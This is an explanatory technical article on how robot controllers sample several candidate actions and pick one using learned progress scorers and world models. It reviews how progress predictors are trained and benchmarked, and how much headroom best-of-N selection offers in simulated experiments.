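# Choosing actions by predicted progress: scoring candidates at inference, and the risks of planning with a learned world model

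## How a system chooses among sampled actions

Best-of-N action selection is a way to control a robot or software agent with an already trained model. At each decision, the system samples several possible actions, estimates how much each would help with the task, and carries out the one with the highest estimate. It then observes the result and repeats the process.

Learned robot controllers typically generate one action, which the robot performs without comparing it to alternatives. Many of them draw that action at random from a learned distribution, so the result can be good or bad. In *TapSampling*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report controllers that succeed on some runs and fail on others under identical conditions. If the distribution contains a good action, drawing several and comparing them gives the system a chance of finding it.

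Sampling and scoring is attractive mainly because extra samples need only computation, while better training needs more robot demonstrations, which people have to produce by hand. The controller's weights stay frozen. The system also checks actions before the arm moves, which matters when it is holding something fragile, such as a glass. The gains can be modest. Zhao and colleagues added sampling and scoring to OpenVLA, an open robot model, and tested it on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with chains of five instructions. The share of chains it finished rose from 42.4% to 48.8%. On a different benchmark, LIBERO-Long, the success rate of π0.5, a stronger model, rose from 96.8% to 98.0%.

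### The decision loop

The *policy* is the model that proposes actions. Its inputs are the instruction and the current observation, which is usually camera images, often with the positions of the robot's joints. In robotics the policy is now often a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a network that *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes as mapping images and language instructions to robot actions. Such a policy often outputs an *action chunk*, a short sequence of motor commands, rather than one command at a time. A *candidate* is one of several chunks that the policy samples at the same moment, before the robot executes any of them.

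Zhang and Shah (2026), in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, write the loop out as an algorithm:

1. The system observes the scene. The observation and the instruction together make up the state, *s*.
2. The policy samples N candidates from that one state. Zhang and Shah use five.
3. A *scorer* gives each candidate a number.
4. The system selects the candidate with the highest number.
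5. The robot executes the chunk, and the loop starts again from a new observation.

Steps 3 and 4 fit into one line, which Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DIVER*, and many others use in nearly the same form:

$$i^{*} = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} f(s, a_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the *i*-th candidate and $f$ is the scorer. The argmax returns only the index of the highest-scoring candidate, so only the order of the scores matters. Adding ten to every score, or doubling them all, doesn't change what the robot does. A scorer can therefore pick the best candidate even if all its scores are wrong, and a small average error doesn't guarantee a good choice.

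The scorer does not have to be a robotics model. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) fine-tunes a multimodal language model, which reads images as well as text, to reason about each proposed action and end with a yes or a no. The system collects several verdicts per action, averages them with yes as 1 and no as 0, and picks the action with the highest average. Instead of choosing the top-scoring action, Zhao and colleagues discard candidates that score below a threshold and execute a score-weighted average of the rest. Averaging makes sense when the remaining candidates are similar, but averaging a reach around the left of a bottle with a reach around the right produces a path through the bottle.

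*Replanning* means returning to the first step with a fresh observation, and systems differ in how soon they do it. Zhang and Shah execute the whole chunk. In *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the model predicts 32 actions and the robot executes 16 before choosing again. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), the controller scores the first ten actions of each of eight chunks and executes only two actions. Frequent replanning corrects mistakes sooner, but the system has to sample and score candidates each time. Scoring chunks instead of single commands spreads that computation over several actions. Zhang and Shah also point out that a chunk gives the scorer a stretch of behaviour to judge, whereas a single command produces only a brief movement.

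The loop comes from model predictive control. In *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, Qin and Badgwell (2003) define this as algorithms that use an explicit model of a plant to predict its response, optimise a sequence of future inputs, apply the first input and repeat the calculation. They trace the idea to a moving-horizon controller that Propoi described in 1963 and to a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus, and they date the first application at Shell Oil to 1973. The systems here keep the cycle but replace the hand-built parts with learned ones.

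### What the score has to measure

"Progress" can mean more than one thing, and whether a scorer works at all depends on which meaning it uses. For example, a robot may have to put a cup on a shelf when its gripper is next to the cup but still open.

*Progress in a state*, $p(s)$, is how much of the task is done. Say 30%.

*The change in progress caused by an action* is $\Delta p(s,a) = p(s') - p(s)$, where $s'$ is the state after the robot has executed the chunk. A clean grasp might raise progress by ten points, and knocking the cup over lowers it.

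The *probability of eventual success after an action*, $P(\text{success} \mid s, a)$, is the chance that the episode ends with the cup on the shelf if the robot executes this chunk now and follows the policy afterwards.

Progress in the current state, $p(s)$, cannot rank the candidates because they all start from that state. A scorer that uses $p(s)$ gives every candidate the same 30%, even if the estimate is perfect. Zhao and colleagues raise this point against the progress and value models that researchers had built as rewards for reinforcement learning. Those models evaluate the present state but don't predict how a candidate motor command would change it. The scorer in *TapSampling* takes the action as an input and predicts the change in progress, which it learns from labels that assume steady progress through each demonstration.

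A state-only estimate can still rank candidate actions if the system applies it to $s'$, the state after each action. Since $p(s)$ is the same for every candidate, ranking by $p(s')$ gives the same order as ranking by $\Delta p$. But the robot has not moved yet, so the system has to predict $s'$ for each candidate.

The other two quantities both depend on the action, so either can rank candidates, but their rankings can differ. Pinching the cup by its rim may get it off the table fastest but leave it slipping, while letting go and gripping again makes no immediate progress but makes a drop less likely. A scorer that uses only the next change in progress ranks the pinch higher. Success probability covers the whole episode, so it also depends on what happens after the action. For example, the same grasp is more likely to succeed under a policy that carries cups carefully.

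The scales also differ. Zhao and colleagues interpret their scores directly, with −10% meaning that the action sets the task back, 10% steady execution and 20% faster execution, so they can use a threshold. Park and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish state-action pairs in successful episodes from pairs in failed ones. Their score is the logarithm of the ratio between a pair's frequency in successes and its frequency in failures. By Bayes' rule, this score increases with the probability of success, so it ranks actions correctly if the classifier is right, but it is not itself that probability. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of its episodes, all equally long. A pair that appears equally often in successes and failures has an 80% chance of success, but a classifier trained on a balanced mixture of the two puts it at 50%. This doesn't change which action scores highest, but a rule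 such as "stop if success is below 60%" would go wrong if it used the classifier's output as the probability of success.

### Two routes from an action to a score

A scorer can map a state and an action directly to a number. *EmbodiedSkills* (2026) gives V-GPS and RoboMonkey as examples. V-GPS reranks actions with a value function (an estimate of future reward) learned from previously recorded data, while RoboMonkey uses a learned vision-language verifier. Such scorers must learn the consequences of actions during training, because they don't predict the state an action would lead to.

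The alternative is to predict the outcome and then judge the prediction, and that takes a *world model*: a learned simulator that predicts what follows from a state and an action. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write it as a probability distribution

$$p_{\theta}(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

over the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the present state and the action, with $\theta$ standing for the learned parameters. They credit an early formulation to Schmidhuber, who added to a controller a second module trained to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The prediction may consist of images, or of something more compact such as a feature vector or the positions of tracked points.

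To be useful for choosing actions, a world model's predictions must depend on the action. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) does not count a model that merely generates plausible future video as a world model. If a video model shows the cup rising smoothly whatever the gripper does, it predicts the same future for every candidate, so all N candidates again get the same score.

With a world model $W$ and a function $R$ that judges outcomes, the scorer becomes $f(s,a) = R(W(s,a))$. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2025) use this scorer in *Inference-Time Enhancement of Generative Robot Policies via Predictive World Modeling*. Their policy predicts 16 steps at a time, their world model predicts the images that would follow, and $R$ is either a small trained network or a vision-language model that picks the most promising predicted outcome. The world model also makes a state-only progress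 estimate usable, since $W$ supplies the missing $s'$.

A *rollout* is a sequence of states produced by applying actions. It is imagined if it comes from a world model and real if the robot executes it. A rollout in an exact simulator falls between the two. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) assumes a simulator that the system can copy and resume at will, and runs candidates forward in the copies without learning a dynamics model. A robot in a kitchen cannot use this method because it has no exact simulator of the kitchen.

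Some recent systems merge the policy and the world model into a *world action model*, one network that generates both an action chunk and a prediction of what the scene will look like after it. An ordinary VLA outputs only the action. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, use the term more broadly, for any policy that couples its action generation to the prediction of observations, even if no separate world model runs at inference. They distinguish this from a world model, which predicts but cannot control anything by itself. Yuan and colleagues sample from a world action model several times, so that each candidate action comes with its own predicted future, then score the futures and execute the action paired with the highest-scoring one. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) feeds a given chunk into the network, generates the future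 for it, and scores the result with a value head, a small output layer that estimates how well things will turn out.

### Choosing from a list and searching for something better

Best-of-N selection chooses from a fixed list of candidates. If the policy proposes five poor grasps, the robot executes the one with the highest score, which may not be the best of the five. A *planner* uses the scores to make new candidates. It changes the actions, scores them again, and repeats this until its budget runs out.

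The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) samples a batch of action sequences from a probability distribution, often a Gaussian, and scores each one. It then refits the distribution to the best-scoring few and samples again. Over several rounds, the samples concentrate where the predicted scores are high.

*Gradient search* starts from one action chunk and uses automatic differentiation through the scorer and the world model to compute how the predicted score would change with each number in the chunk. It then moves the chunk a small step in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. Unlike CEM, which needs only the scores, gradient search needs every part of the calculation to be differentiable, which rules out scoring with a language model that answers yes or no.

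Qi and colleagues tried both ranking and gradient search with the same policy and world model. Their gradient search starts from a chunk sampled by the policy, because the score has many local peaks and a search from a bad start ends at a poor one. They also had to hold constant the random noise from which their world model generates images. When the noise varied, the gradients pointed in a different direction at each step and the search failed. Ranking 20 chunks takes 20 world-model predictions, which can run in parallel. Refining each of the 20 for 30 steps takes 600 predictions, and the 30 steps have to run one after another. Gradient search can find a better action than any the policy proposed, but it can also find one whose predicted result is better and whose real result is not.

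### Four ways to grasp a cup

In the earlier example of the open gripper beside the cup, the policy samples four action chunks, and the scorer predicts how many percentage points of progress each would add. The right-hand column shows what each chunk would actually do, which the system never sees in advance. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| A: close on the handle | +8 | +12 |
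| B: close on the body from the side | +11 | +10 |
| C: pinch the rim from above, fast | +14 | −6 |
| D: move slightly closer and wait | +2 | +2 |

The system picks C, which has the highest score. The gripper clips the rim, the cup falls over, and progress drops by six points. The handle grasp would have gained twelve points. Choosing at random among the four would have gained 4.5 on average, so in this case using the scorer was worse than having none.

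The scorer was reasonably accurate by the usual measure, with errors of at most four points on A, B and D. The system chose badly because the scorer overestimated C by 20 points, which ranked it first. If the scorer had instead underestimated C by 20 points, rating it at −26, the system would have executed B and gained ten points, two fewer than the best available.

After the mistake, the system observes the cup lying on its side and samples four new action chunks. Sampling again helps only if the policy can pick up a fallen cup.

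## Training a model to predict task progress

A progress predictor learns from recorded episodes, which contain images and motor commands but no measurement of progress. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that a single image often cannot supply this measurement, because progress depends on the task and on what has already happened. A gripper next to a cup on a shelf may have just put the cup there, or it may be about to take it away. Developers therefore train the model on a substitute label that they can compute, and the model learns that label's errors.

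### Elapsed time as a label

The cheapest label is the fraction of a successful demonstration that has gone by. In a demonstration of *T* frames, frame *t* gets

$$p_t = t/T$$

Robometer, a general-purpose progress model for robots, learns from this label on its successful demonstrations. As Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, describe it, the network spreads its prediction over ten bins between 0 and 1. The loss is the average cross-entropy between the predicted distribution $\hat p_t$ and the label:

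$$\mathcal{L}_{prog} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{Project}(p_t),\, \hat p_t\big)$$

"Project" divides the label between the two nearest bin centres. To get a single number at inference, the model averages the bin centres, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

The elapsed-time label counts every frame as equal progress. Suppose a demonstrator needs 100 frames to put a cup on a shelf. The robot has gripped the cup by frame 40, opens the gripper and takes the same grip again from frame 41 to frame 60, and carries the cup for the last 40 frames. The label rises from 0.40 to 0.60 during the regrasp, even though the task doesn't advance. If only the 80 useful frames counted, the label would stay at 0.50 throughout the regrasp. The elapsed-time label is therefore 0.10 too low when the regrasp starts and 0.10 too high when it ends, and the model learns to predict as much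 progress per frame for regrasping the cup as for carrying it.

*Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared progress labels on a real robot arm. The labels determined which steps of the demonstrations to emphasise in training, and the resulting policies were compared with plain imitation of every step. The policy trained with elapsed-time labels did worse than plain imitation in all eight combinations of task and data quality. On the harder peg-in-hole task with noisy demonstrations, it succeeded in 10% of trials, against 20% for plain imitation. Each figure comes from 30 trials, so this gap is only three trials.

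### Distance, stages and outcomes

A label can instead count what remains to be done. Seconds to completion is one version, but it still comes from the clock: a slow, correct execution has more time to go than a fast one in the same state. Wang, Tang and colleagues measure the remainder in space. Their method, PRIME, joins all the demonstrations of a task into one graph, with a node for each recorded state. Edges connect consecutive frames, and they also connect states from different demonstrations if the robot's position is nearly the same and the camera images look alike. The length *w* of an edge is the distance that the tool and the gripper's fingertips move, with a weight on the fingertips. The label is the length of the shortest path to a successful end state:

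$$d(s_t) = \min_{\text{paths to success}} \sum_{(s_i,s_j)} w(s_i,s_j)$$

For online reinforcement learning, a network learns to predict $d$ by minimizing squared error. The progress over a chunk of $H$ steps is $d(s_t) - d(s_{t+H})$, which is zero if the agent idles and negative if it drifts away from the goal.

On the harder peg task with noisy demonstrations, PRIME's labels raised success to 70%, compared with 36.7% for a predictor trained in Robometer's way. The labels depend on the graph connecting the right states. When Wang, Tang and colleagues replayed edges between demonstrations on the robot, over 99.4% were physically possible, and the exceptions involved a held object that had rotated by less than 3°. The graph covers only states recorded for that task. Its distances measure how far the robot moves, so if the peg falls out of the gripper, only the image comparison can distinguish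 that state from one where the robot still holds it.

A human annotator can divide a task into stages, for example by marking where grasping ends and carrying begins. Each stage receives a fixed share of the total progress, and the label rises linearly within the stage. SARM, an earlier progress model, uses this method. With stages, a slow grasp no longer shifts the labels for carrying, but the labels within each stage still depend on elapsed time, and a misplaced boundary distorts the labels on both sides of it.

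REMORA extends stage labels to mistakes. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, had annotators mark the frames in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. During an error of *L* frames, the label falls by

$$\beta = \min(\alpha,\; v/L)$$

per frame, where $\alpha$ is the rate at which it had been rising and $v$ is its value when the error began. After the error it climbs again, at whatever rate brings it to the end of the stage on time. Suppose an annotator treats the 100-frame cup demonstration as one stage and marks the regrasp as an error. The label rises by 0.01 a frame to 0.40, falls by 0.01 a frame to 0.20, and then rises by 0.02 a frame to 1. At frame 60 the elapsed-time label is 0.60 and REMORA's is 0.20. REMORA's has the right sign, but its size is a convention. The deduction grows with the length of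 the error, so a cup that falls in five frames costs less than twenty frames of harmless fumbling.

The model also has to identify the current stage of the task. REMORA keeps a small visual memory for each camera, updates it at every frame, and predicts a distribution over progress values. If the images fit both an early stage at 0.2 and a late one at 0.8, averaging would give 0.5, which matches neither. REMORA instead picks the peak nearest to its previous estimate. This keeps the estimate steady while still letting it fall, but it could also hold the estimate on a wrong peak for as long as that peak remains in the distribution.

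The training dataset, ReSTEP, contains 3,156 episodes (about 15.7 hours) of a robot turning parcels label-up and scanning medicine bottles. Wang, Niu and colleagues report more accurate and more consistent estimates than SARM's on both tasks. The bottle task is the better test of setbacks because its data contain 400 marked errors, compared with 18 in the parcel data. Every episode ends in success, so the data include mistakes and recoveries but no tasks that the robot failed to finish.

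Outcome labels do use failed episodes. If an episode earns a reward of 1 when it ends in success and nothing otherwise, the discounted outcome at frame *t* is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\gamma^{\,T-t} & \text{if the episode succeeds}\\ 0 & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. For $\gamma = 0.99$, a frame 50 steps before success gets 0.61 and a frame 100 steps before it gets 0.37. A network that fits these labels with a squared-error loss learns the average outcome from each state. One failed episode gives zeros to all its frames, including a perfect grasp long before the drop, and only many similar episodes can average this out.

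The average also depends on the policy that collected the data. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, point out that expected return can stay high after a setback if recovery is likely. Expected return is therefore a poor measure of how much of the task is done, but the chance of eventual success may be more useful for choosing an action. Value functions in offline reinforcement learning also estimate expected return.

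### Why a clock passes the usual test

On demonstrations that succeed without setbacks, elapsed fraction, time to completion and discounted outcome all put the frames in the same order, because each depends only on the clock. The most common test of progress predictors checks for that order. *Value-order correlation* (VOC) is the correlation between the predictions $v_k$ for the frames of a successful video and the times $t_k$ of those frames:

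$$\mathrm{VOC} = \mathrm{corr}\big((v_1,\dots,v_K),\,(t_1,\dots,t_K)\big)$$

Some researchers use rank correlation and others use ordinary linear correlation. A predictor that ignores the images and outputs $v_k = t_k/T$ scores exactly 1 on both.

Suppose that predictor is used to choose an action at frame 40 of the cup task, where the policy samples four chunks of ten frames each. All four end at frame 50, so the predictor gives each of them 0.50, including the one that knocks the cup over. A predictor can therefore have a perfect VOC and still be unable to rank two actions from the same state.

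Liang, Lin and colleagues included this clock as a control in their benchmark of 27 evaluators. Its VOC of 1.000 was higher than any real model's. The clock scored zero on *Kendall's τ*, which they computed from how a model ranks the final states of different executions of one task. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, with ties counting for neither. The clock gives every finished execution the same score, so all its pairs are ties.

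### What successful episodes leave out

In a dataset of successful demonstrations, every recorded state led to success. Progress labels based on elapsed time never decrease, and outcome labels are never zero. A model trained only on this data has no basis for judging how far a mistake sets the task back or whether the robot can recover from it. For example, if no demonstrator pinched a cup by its rim, the data doesn't show what happens when a robot does. The model will still score that grasp, but it can only extrapolate from grasps that worked, and a bad grasp may differ from a good one by a centimetre. Suboptimal episodes add examples in which the robot completes half the task or completes it badly.

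Developers often create failure examples from successful demonstrations. ReWiND, an earlier reward model, learns from demonstrations played partly backwards, with progress labels that fall as the video reverses. Liang, Lin and colleagues object that real setbacks unfold forwards in time. A reversed video of an arm carrying a cup shows the arm retracing its path with the cup still in hand, which doesn't look like a cup slipping out of the gripper. Developers also pair successful videos with instructions for different tasks. This teaches the model to tell tasks apart, but a failure such as putting the right object in the wrong basket is subtler, because the instruction stays the same and only one relation in the scene changes.

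Real failures are common in robot data but hard to label. If a robot lifted the cup, dropped it and then pushed it around, it isn't obvious whether it has done 10% of the task or 30%. It is easy to say that a successful episode went better than this one. Robometer learns from such comparisons as well as from its elapsed-time labels.

Robometer starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model with four billion parameters. During training it reads an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. It predicts progress and success at every frame of the first video, and at the end it predicts which video carries out the instruction better. With *u* as the output for that last question, the comparison loss is

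$$\mathcal{L}_{pref} = \begin{cases}-\log \sigma(u) & \text{if the first video is better}\\ -\log\big(1-\sigma(u)\big) & \text{if the second is better}\end{cases}$$

where $\sigma$ squashes *u* into a probability. The total loss adds this to the progress loss above and a similar loss for success. Some pairs set a success against a failure on the same instruction, or a better attempt against a worse one. Others set a video of the right task against a video of a different task, or a forward clip against a partly reversed one. None of this requires anyone to put a percentage on a failed episode. The training set, RBM-1M, has over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, as well as human videos and simulations.

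To find out which parts mattered, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained versions without some of them and tested these versions on recordings from three institutions not in the training set.

| Training | VOC | Kendall's τ | Final score, successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Plus comparisons, without failed episodes | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Plus failed episodes | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

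The ability to rank episodes doubled while VOC hardly changed, so VOC alone would not have shown the benefit of the comparisons and the failure data. In a smaller simulated experiment, adding 1,929 failed episodes to 1,709 successes raised Kendall's τ from 0.74 to 0.92.

Robometer's scores also worked as rewards for reinforcement learning on a real robot. On one task, training with them raised the success rate of π0, a pretrained policy, from 20% to 85%. Training with scores from RoboReward, a vision-language model fine-tuned to grade episodes from 1 to 5, raised the same policy's success rate to 55%, partly because RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object.

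These results concern whole episodes. Most of Robometer's training pairs are easy to tell apart because one robot finishes the job and the other doesn't. Two action chunks from the same state may differ only in where the fingers close, so comparing episodes correctly doesn't show that a model can compare such chunks correctly.

### Reading a probability instead of a written number

A pretrained vision-language model may already be able to recognize a finished task, in which case it needs no progress labels. Generative Value Learning (GVL) gives such a model the frames of a video in shuffled order and prompts it for a completion percentage for each. Shuffling keeps the model from simply giving each frame a higher percentage than the last. GVL works acceptably with some proprietary models and badly with open ones.

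Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that open models understand the videos but are bad at writing numbers. Their method shows the model the video so far, states that the robot completes the given task, and asks whether the statement is true. The model doesn't have to write an answer. TOPReward reads off the probability that its next word would be "True":

$$r_t = \log p_\theta(\text{“True”} \mid \text{frames } 1 \dots t,\ \text{instruction})$$

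Repeating this for longer and longer stretches of the video produces a progress curve. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the model, GVL reached a VOC of 0.218 on 33 public robot datasets and TOPReward reached 0.874. On 497 successful episodes that the researchers collected and annotated, GVL scored 0.316, TOPReward 0.942 and Robometer 0.858. With Gemini-2.5-Pro, however, GVL scored 0.572 and TOPReward only 0.430. Chen, Harrison and colleagues suggest that Gemini's compulsory chat format partly explains this, since adding a chat format to the open models also lowered TOPReward's scores.

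Other groups measured much lower scores for TOPReward. In the tests by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, it had a VOC of 0.40 on unfamiliar scenes and a Kendall's τ of 0.13. Liang, Lin and colleagues measured 0.38 and 0.08. Both groups used linear correlation, while Chen, Harrison and colleagues used rank correlation. This difference can't explain the gap, because TOPReward's linear correlation in its developers' own test was 0.915. The prompt format may explain some of the gap, and the choice of videos may explain more. Until someone runs the different set-ups on the same videos, the high figures are best read as results only for the successful recordings they came from.

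TOPReward plots progress between 0 and 1 by rescaling each episode so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes approximately 1. Even a failed episode therefore reaches about 1 at some point, so comparing episodes, or the predicted outcomes of candidate actions, requires the raw log-probability. Zhang, Wu and colleagues regard such scores from untrained models as a prior about meaning rather than a calibrated measure of progress.

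### How current predictors handle falling progress

RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark published by Liang, Lin and colleagues in November 2026, tests what VOC misses. It consists of 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies on 52 tasks, with their natural failures left in. Annotators marked when the robot met each condition of the task and when a condition it had met no longer held. The researchers compared the state of the task at one-second intervals. The state changed in 17,381 of these transitions, and progress fell in only 1,702 of those, just under 10%.

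With so few falls, a model can seem accurate without ever predicting one. The benchmark therefore reports an F1 score for falls, which combines precision (the share of predicted falls that were real) with recall (the share of real falls that the model predicted). It also reports *Macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls. A predictor that always answers "rising" gets a Macro-F1 of 0.474, which is higher than the scores of nine of the 18 specialised single-camera models.

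| Evaluator | VOC | Kendall's τ | F1 on falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| TOPReward (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 0.379 | 0.081 | 0.182 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

Of the specialised models that use a single camera, VLAC-Cut is the best at detecting falls in progress. Its training videos include annotated failures and recoveries. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, does better but still misses three quarters of the falls. Robometer detects 26% of them, and only 18% of the falls it predicts are real. When progress was rising, the median specialised model wrongly predicted a fall a quarter of the time.

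Whether a model detects a fall in progress also depends on the cause. General-purpose models predict a fall far more often for drops and failed releases than they do overall, but hardly more often than usual when the robot puts an object in the wrong place. The motion then looks just like a success, and only checking the destination against the instruction shows the difference. Specialised models do better on misplaced objects, though none catches more than half of these cases. The camera may also fail to show any evidence of the task. On 22 such videos, six of the seven general-purpose models still reported rising progress in more than half the transitions when they compared frames two at a time.

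Larger models barely helped. Within a model series, moving to the larger version changed Macro-F1 by between −0.007 and +0.027. The form of the question mattered much more. Asking the same general-purpose model about pairs of frames instead of the whole video changed its score by up to 0.171. Liang, Lin and colleagues trace the weakness to the training data, the representation of the task and the way people query and test the models. The size comparison covers specialised models of two to eight billion parameters, so it doesn't rule out gains from much larger ones, but it suggests that enlarging such a model won't make up for labels that never fall.

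The same models can be good at judging finished work. The execution that GPT-6.1 Sol gave the highest final score was the most complete one in 85% of cases, against 44% for a random choice. RoboReward has the lowest F1 on falls among the specialised models, yet 93% of the executions in its top-scoring tenth were fully complete, against 47% in a random selection. Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that a model only needs to rank whole executions to choose among candidate actions or executions, which the strongest models can already do. That holds for finished episodes, but a robot choosing its next action chunk has to compare outcomes perhaps a second apart. The benchmark's one-second transitions are closer to that task than its rankings of final states.

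## Producing candidate actions and checking that a better one is among them

Even a perfect scorer makes no difference if every candidate leads to the same result. If all the chunks a policy samples for the cup are nearly the same rim pinch, the robot pinches the rim whichever one it executes. The system therefore has to produce candidates with different results, and its developers need a way to check that some are better than what the policy would have done without the scorer.

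### Ways to produce candidates

*Repeated sampling* runs the policy several times on the same observation. Many current policies turn random noise into an action chunk, so sampling new noise produces a new chunk. Each candidate is something the policy might have done by itself, which keeps it close to the demonstrations. Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues note in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* that picking one of these samples at random gives the same distribution of actions as sampling once. A random pick is therefore a useful control, because any gain over it must come from the scorer.

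Fresh noise doesn't always produce a different strategy. *SEAM* (2026) says that flow-matching policies, a common type that starts from noise, map different noise samples to different strategies, such as grasping from above or from the side. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for diffusion policies, which remove noise from an action step by step. The robot had to push a T-shaped block into a target orientation and could turn it either way. Every training batch contained both directions equally often, yet the trained policies could turn the block the same way in nearly all their runs. This happened with all ten training seeds. The favoured direction differed between seeds, but extra samples from any one of these policies mostly repeat one strategy.

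Replanning generates each new chunk from new noise. When samples do differ in strategy, two successive chunks can therefore follow incompatible strategies, as *SEAM* explains. For example, a robot that has started to reach from above may switch halfway to reaching from the side.

*Random perturbation* samples a few chunks from the policy, fits a Gaussian distribution to them and draws the remaining candidates from that distribution, as RoboMonkey does. This takes less computation because the extra candidates need no further runs of the policy. But like averaging, it can produce a path through the bottle if the original chunks pass it on different sides.

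A system can also vary the instruction. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, have a vision-language model reword it and then sample actions for each wording. They compared this method with repeated sampling and Gaussian perturbation on 1,000 recorded robot states, measuring how far the closest candidate was from the demonstrator's action. This error *e* fell with the number of candidates *k* roughly as a power law:

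$$\log e \approx \log a + b \log k$$

Here *a* and *b* are fitted constants, with *b* negative. Some fall in error is inevitable, since adding candidates can't move the closest one further away. More usefully, rewording gave lower errors than the other two methods, and sampling several actions per wording lowered them further. But the test doesn't measure task success, so a grasp from the other side of the cup might work just as well and would still count as a large error.

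*Deliberate displacement* takes one chunk from the policy and shifts it. In *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, Gao, Cao and colleagues add a constant to the three position commands in every step of the chunk:

$$a'_{k,0:3} = \mathrm{clip}(a_{k,0:3} + \kappa e_d,\, -1,\, 1)$$

The vector $e_d$ points forwards, backwards, left, right, up or down relative to the robot's base, and $\kappa$ sets the size of the shift. The clipping keeps each command within its permitted range. The rotation and gripper commands stay the same. With $\kappa$ at 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, the gripper ends up about 2, 5 and 10 cm from where the original chunk would have taken it. The six shifted chunks and the original make seven candidates.

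Candidates can also be different kinds of action. In *ForkCast* (2026), the robot can execute the policy's chunk; move the camera and act on the new view; or follow a newly planned approach, close the gripper and return control to the policy.

Each of these methods trades variety among the candidates against similarity to the scorer's training data. A sample from the policy is usually competent and resembles that data. Shifting a good grasp by 10 cm will usually make it miss, and the scorer may have seen few such misses. But if the policy's own grasp is 10 cm off, only a large shift can correct it.

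### Headroom and same-state branching

*Headroom* is the most that any scorer could gain from a set of candidates. Let $p_c$ be the probability of eventual success after candidate $c$. For N candidates, the headroom over a random choice is

$$O^{*} = \max_c p_c - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N} p_c$$

If four grasps have success probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.6 and the headroom is 0.3. If all four have a probability of 0.6, the headroom is zero. To see how much a scorer could improve on the current policy, developers can subtract the success probability of the policy's default chunk, rather than the average, from the highest probability.

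A robot can't try four grasps on the same cup and take three of them back. In a simulator it can, by *same-state branching*:

1. The policy runs until a decision point, and the simulator saves its complete state.
2. The policy samples the candidates.
3. The simulator restores the saved state and executes one candidate, after which the policy continues to the end of the episode.
4. The simulator repeats the third step for every other candidate, and the researchers compare the outcomes.

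Yuan and colleagues did this in September 2026 with Cosmos Policy, a world action model with two billion parameters, in RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark of household tasks. They ran three episodes of each of four tasks and saved the first four decision points of every episode, which gave 48 states. With 16 candidates per state, they ran 768 continuations. Choosing uniformly at random among the candidates succeeded 68.9% of the time. An *outcome oracle*, a hypothetical selector that uses the outcomes of all the continuations to pick a successful one whenever one exists, reached 79.2%.

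The 10.3-point gap came from six of the 48 states. In the other 42, the candidates all succeeded or all failed, so the choice made no difference. In the six, 17.7% of candidates succeeded on average, while the oracle always picked one that succeeded. Its 82.3-point advantage there averages to 10.3 points over all 48 states. Four of the six states came from a single attempt to turn off a stove, and without that episode the gap shrinks to 4.0 points.

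Wider spacing between the actions didn't help. Yuan and colleagues chose the four most widely separated candidates from a pool of 32, instead of the first four. The average distance between actions grew by about a third, but the oracle's success rate stayed at 72.9%. Chunks that are far apart numerically can still have the same effect, such as closing the same door.

They then tried three scorers on the same candidates. The *learned value* came from the model's own value head. *SSIM*, a standard measure of image similarity, compared the predicted image with the current one. The *progress judgement* was a vision-language model's probability that the task was more complete in the predicted image than in the current one. In a second experiment, they took one decision from each of 64 episodes, at various stages of the task, and the robot executed all 32 actions of each chunk instead of the first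 16.

| Selection rule | Success, 48 early states | Success, 64 states, full chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 68.9% | 50.2% |
| Learned value | 66.7% | 51.6% |
| Image similarity | 68.8% | 50.0% |
| Vision-language progress | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Outcome oracle | 79.2% | 59.4% |

None of the scorers recovered much of the gap. In the six states where the choice mattered, the learned value and the progress judgement never picked a successful candidate, and image similarity did so only once. Random choice would have succeeded in about one of the six, so there are too few states to show that the scorers are worse than chance. The learned value's gain in the second experiment is also uncertain, with a 95% range from −2.8 to +5.8 points.

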